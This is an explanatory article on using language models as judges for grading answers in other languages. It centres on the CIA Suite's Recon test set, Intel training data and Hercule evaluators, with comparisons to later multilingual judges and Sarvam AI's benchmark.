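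*Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) used reference-guided scoring because FBI had found it the most reliable. Even with a reference, the LLM judges' scores tracked the number of factual errors in an answer less closely than those of other automatic methods.

The best results come from narrow tasks with detailed rules. *DREAMS* (2025), a system that runs materials simulations, uses a judge to check each step before running it. Five Claude models, given rules written for this job, each made between 4 and 17 mistakes on 145 test cases, and newer models made fewer. Each case was either valid or had one planted defect. These results suggest that specific questions help, although checking simulation settings is very different from grading an essay.

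*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to ordinary text. It breaks a broad criterion such as coherence into yes-or-no questions and computes the grade from the answers. Across 12 evaluator models, this raised the average agreement between evaluators by 0.45, and the grades correlated strongly with human judgements. A developer can also see from the yes-or-no answers where a text lost marks, which a single number can't show. But agreement and correlation can be high even when evaluators miss errors. Twelve models may agree because they all overlooked the same missing fact, so planted errors would better test whether the checklist works.

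## The CIA Suite: grading other languages with English reference answers

The FBI study covered only English. It found that evaluators catch more errors when they have a reference answer, but good reference answers are scarce in other languages. A few months later, Doddapaneni and Khan led the cross-lingual evaluation paper. They and their colleagues proposed having the evaluator check a Hindi or Telugu answer against an English reference. A developer then needs only one reference answer per question, rather than one for each language.

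They also trained an evaluator for the task, because earlier studies had found that trained evaluators did better than general models. There was some reason to doubt this, since the only trained evaluator tested in FBI, Prometheus 2, had done worst. Their CIA Suite (for Cross Lingual Auto Evaluation) consists of a test set called Recon, a training set called Intel and a family of evaluators called Hercule, after Agatha Christie's Hercule Poirot.

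### Recon, Intel and Hercule

Recon has 500 prompts in six languages: Bengali, German, French, Hindi, Telugu and Urdu. Half the prompts come from BigGenBench, an English benchmark with a separate rubric for each question, and the rest come from other English test sets, including FBI. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote rubrics for them, along with English reference answers meant to deserve 5 out of 5.

GPT-4o also wrote the answers to be graded. The team gave it a target score from 1 to 5 and asked for an answer that would deserve exactly that score, so each answer had a correct grade before any evaluator saw it. There were equal numbers of answers at each score, and the team checked that they matched their targets. One person per language translated the prompts by hand. GPT-4o translated the answers and people corrected the translations, with instructions to keep the mistakes in bad answers.

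Intel has 100,000 training examples per language. They come from the Feedback Collection, an English dataset that GPT-4 generated for training the first Prometheus evaluator. GPT-4o translated the prompts and answers, and everything else stayed in English. Human experts checked 100 translations in each language and rejected fewer than 5%.

The team made Hercule by fine-tuning (further training) Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, on the examples in Intel. They made a separate version for each language, and each version learned to write feedback in English before giving a score.

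### From prompt to score

One Hindi prompt in Recon lists personal details about a woman called Alice, including her zip code, with a warning not to discuss the zip code for privacy reasons. It then asks for the zip code. The answer to be graded, also in Hindi, means "I'm not going to give out the zip code."

Hercule receives the rest of its input in English. The reference answer is a longer, more polite refusal. The rubric gives a score of 1 to an answer that reveals the code, 2 to one that hints at it, and 5 to one that clearly refuses. Hercule wrote a paragraph of feedback about how the answer protects Alice's privacy, then gave the answer a 5.

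This is the right score, but the feedback also praises the answer for having fewer than five sentences, "thus meeting the length requirement". Neither the prompt nor the rubric has a length requirement. The phrase may come from Hercule's training data. Developers who use the feedback to understand a score should know that it can cite requirements that were never set.

### Agreement with the intended scores

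The team compared each evaluator's scores with the intended ones using linear weighted kappa. This measures how far apart two sets of scores are, relative to how far apart they would be by chance:

κ = 1 − (Σ |i − j| × O_ij) / (Σ |i − j| × E_ij)

O_ij is the share of answers with a correct score of i and an evaluator score of j. E_ij is the share expected by chance, which is the share of answers with a correct score of i multiplied by the share the evaluator scored j. The top of the fraction is the average gap between the two scores, and the bottom is the average gap expected by chance.

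Suppose the correct scores for five answers are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the evaluator gives them 2, 2, 3, 5 and 5. Two scores are off by one point, so the average gap is 2/5 = 0.4. Pairing every correct score with every evaluator score gives 25 pairs with an average gap of 1.6, so kappa is 1 − 0.4/1.6 = 0.75. If the evaluator instead scores four answers correctly but gives a 5 to the answer that should get a 1, the average gap is 0.8 and kappa falls to 0.5.

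| Evaluator | Trained on Intel | Average kappa on Recon |
|---|---|---|
| Hercule (Llama-3.1-8B) | Yes | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 0.71 |
| Aya 23 8B | Yes | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | No | 0.62 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | 0.56 |
| Gemma 7B | Yes | 0.39 |

Because Recon's correct scores are evenly spread, Hercule's 0.73 means it was off by roughly 0.4 points on average, compared with almost 0.6 for GPT-4o. Even the trained 3B model beat Llama-3.1-405B, which is over 100 times larger. Gemma 7B did unusually poorly. Something probably went wrong in its training, since the much smaller Gemma 2B averaged 0.62 in the three languages where the team tested it.

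The team also trained Sarvam-2B, an Indian-language model from the company that Doddapaneni later joined. It averaged 0.57 in the same three languages, below Gemma 2B. The team found this counter-intuitive and suggested that Gemma had learned from more varied data.

Reference answers helped here too. When the team trained and tested Hercule without them, its average fell from 0.73 to 0.66. They also tried references in the answer's own language, which gave a kappa of 0.73, slightly below the 0.75 with English references. But they ran this comparison only in French, because translation was expensive and many texts in other languages were too long for the model. French is one of the languages in which an English reference should work best, so the result is weak evidence about Telugu.

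Training only on the original English data worked badly, with an average of 0.50. The Hindi score was just 0.08, even though the same model scored 0.61 in Bengali and Llama-3.1 officially supports Hindi. A fault in the model's output, such as scores in the wrong format, seems more likely than an inability to grade Hindi. Without Hindi, the average is still only 0.58.

Training on any one of the six languages gave an average score of 0.68 to 0.71 across all of them. The authors concluded that evaluators can generalise to related languages, but the results suggest they can also generalise to more distant ones. The German version scored 0.70 in Hindi, and the Hindi version scored 0.76 in German. The model may mainly learn how to compare an answer in another language with an English reference. Versions trained on other languages did worse in Telugu, scoring only 0.56 to 0.62.

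A developer might also prefer one evaluator to six. Averaging the weights of the six versions gave one model with a kappa of 0.72, compared with 0.69 for a single model trained on all the data. In Telugu, the averaged model did worse than the separate Telugu model (0.64 against 0.69).

### Comparison with human raters

The Recon scores probably overstate how well Hercule grades. GPT-4o wrote Recon's answers to fit target scores, and GPT-4 had written Hercule's training answers in much the same way. Hercule may have learned to recognise what a GPT model writes when asked for a three-point answer, which is of little use for grading a real chatbot.

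The team therefore ran a second test on ordinary answers from Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-4o-mini to 100 prompts in each of four languages. Three native speakers scored each answer, and the team correlated their average scores with each evaluator's.

| | Bengali | Hindi | Telugu | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hercule | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
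| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Agreement between raters | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

This is better evidence than the Recon scores, and Hercule still does well for its size. It leads in three languages, but in Hindi it trails both GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. Its average of 0.62 is only slightly above Llama-3.1-405B's 0.59.

With only 100 answers, a correlation of 0.42 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.24 to 0.57, so the lead in Bengali could easily be luck. The leads over GPT-4o in Telugu and Urdu are more convincing.

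The raters also often disagreed with one another. An evaluator can still agree with their average more than they agree with each other, because averaging cancels out some individual quirks. But low agreement makes the average an unreliable standard, especially with only three raters. Correlation also doesn't measure any tendency to score everything too high, which Hercule had.

### Where Hercule goes wrong

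When Hercule got a score wrong on Recon, the score was usually too high. Doddapaneni and colleagues looked at the cases where it was off by two points or more and found that, on reasoning questions, it often ignored the reference answer and tried to solve the problem itself. They report that its solutions were usually right in German and French but often wrong in languages with less training data.

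One example is a puzzle about seating six people at a round table, in which Frank refuses to sit next to Ben. The answer to be graded seats them together. Hercule identified the error in French and gave the answer a 2, but in Telugu it gave the same answer a 5 and wrote that the arrangement satisfied everyone.

The puzzle is flawed because the other five people each name the two neighbours they want, and seating them that way makes a closed circle with no room for Frank. The reference answer, which is supposed to deserve a 5, separates Anna from Eve. The authors had reviewed only a sample of the references, so other items may have similar problems.

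Hercule sometimes made mistakes in German too. One question asks for the four most important considerations in a moral dilemma, and the rubric lists the four correct ones. The answer contained none of them, which should earn a 1, but Hercule gave it a 4 and praised its insight.

Llama's tokenizer also splits Telugu words into many more tokens than English words, so about 20% of Telugu examples exceeded the 4,096-token limit, compared with 5% of Bengali ones. This may help explain why Hercule's lowest score on Recon was in Telugu.

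### Does the training help on other data?

Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) ran the most useful independent test of this approach in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*. They trained Llama-based judges other than Hercule on the Feedback Collection, translated into Spanish and Basque, and tested them on Recon and on FLASK, a set of 2,000 answers that people had scored. The table shows how closely scores from Latxa, a version of Llama adapted to Basque, correlate with the correct scores in that language.

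| Judge | Recon | FLASK |
|---|---|---|
| Latxa 8B, before training | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Latxa 8B, after training | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Latxa 70B, before training | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Latxa 70B, after training | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

The trained 8B judge beats GPT-5.2 on Recon but gets only about half of GPT-5.2's correlation on FLASK. Fine-tuning helped the small model on both tests, so it was a sensible choice for a model of Hercule's size, but it made the large model worse at matching human scores. Much of Hercule's lead over GPT-4o on Recon would probably also disappear on FLASK.

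The same study supports the other half of the CIA paper's argument. On Recon, judges did better when the rubric and reference stayed in English. When tested with English rubrics and references, judges trained the same way reached a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.56 for those trained on fully translated material. This partly makes up for the CIA paper having made the comparison only in French, although the advantage mostly disappeared on FLASK.

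### Later multilingual judges

Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) compared Hercule with their own multilingual judges in *M-Prometheus*. In two of their tests, *MM-Eval* (2024) and M-RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two answers. MM-Eval covers 18 languages and includes problems specific to multilingual use, such as spotting an answer that mixes languages, while M-RewardBench is a translated English benchmark. A third test, LitEval, measures how well a judge's ranking of literary translations matches a human one.

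For the last test, Qwen2.5-3B wrote 30 answers to each request in French, Chinese and Hindi, and the judge picked one as the best. The figure is how often the chosen answer would beat the model's usual one, so 50% means the judge didn't help.

| Judge | MM-Eval | M-RewardBench | LitEval | Picking from 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hercule | 49% | 65% | 0.35 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, not trained to judge | 66% | 78% | 0.18 | 56% |
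| M-Prometheus 7B | 70% | 78% | 0.44 | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 86% | 0.39 | not tested |

Hercule did no better than guessing on MM-Eval, though the test is partly unfair to it because it was trained only to grade single answers in six languages. It did much better at the more practical job of picking good answers, where it came close to M-Prometheus 7B and slightly beat the 14B version.

Pombal and colleagues trained M-Prometheus on examples that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote directly in each language. They found that translated data gave worse results on every test except M-RewardBench, and they suspect that translation looked effective in the CIA paper because Recon is itself translated. M-Prometheus also agrees poorly with human scores, reaching only 0.23 on FLASK in Basque in the study by Zubiaga and colleagues.

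Newer general models are far more consistent across languages, at least when a question has a definite answer. In *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, Liu, Fan and Fu (2026) asked judges whether answers to multiple-choice questions were correct, using the same questions in 23 languages. GPT-6.1 gave the same verdict as in English 97.8% of the time. But when it rated the quality of open-ended responses in 47 language varieties, its ratings correlated with human ratings at only 0.30, and those of two other judges at 0.29 and 0.31. Even a judge that is consistent across languages therefore needs to be checked against human ratings.

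One of those judges was Jev, a cheap model that outputs probabilities instead of text. In languages with little training data, most of its errors came from accepting incorrect answers that it had rejected in English. Hercule was similarly lenient in the Telugu seating puzzle. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) describes a judge trained to give the same verdict in different languages. That judge improved most in languages with less data.

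The advice to keep instructions in English may not suit every model. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, tested four open models as judges in 27 languages, mostly on answers written by people. Translating the instructions into the answer's language made Gemma 3 score answers an average of 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale, but made Aya Expanse score them an average of 0.32 points lower. The choice of judge explained about seven times as much of the variation in scores as the choice of prompt.

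Many researchers still don't check their judges in the languages they use. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers, including the one on the CIA Suite. Ten used a GPT model as their only judge, and eight didn't compare the judge with human or other correct labels. Doddapaneni and colleagues checked their judges better than most, though with a small sample.

### Sarvam AI's benchmark

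Sarvam AI used English references in a benchmark for the models it released in 2026. Doddapaneni works there, but the company doesn't credit any individuals for the benchmark, so there is no evidence that he had a part in it.

The benchmark starts from 110 English prompts, with 50 for general chat and 20 each for science and engineering, mathematics, and coding. Sarvam AI translated them into all 22 of India's scheduled languages, in both the native script and the Latin letters that many Indians use for messaging, which makes 4,840 prompts. Google's Gemini 3 compares two models' answers on fluency, correct use of the language and script, usefulness and verbosity.

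Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 wrote the English references, and Gemini 3 uses them only to judge usefulness, which includes correctness. Sarvam AI gives a reason close to the CIA paper's, that judging complex reasoning directly in languages with little data can be "noisy and inconsistent". It makes sense to judge fluency separately, because an English reference can show whether a Tamil answer has the right facts but not whether it is in good Tamil.

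Sarvam 105B won 90% of its comparisons on average, and the smaller Sarvam 30B won 89%. These figures depend on which models they faced, and Sarvam was testing its own products. It also didn't publish a comparison of Gemini 3's verdicts with those of human raters, which would be most useful in languages such as Bodo and Santali, where a judge is more likely to make mistakes.
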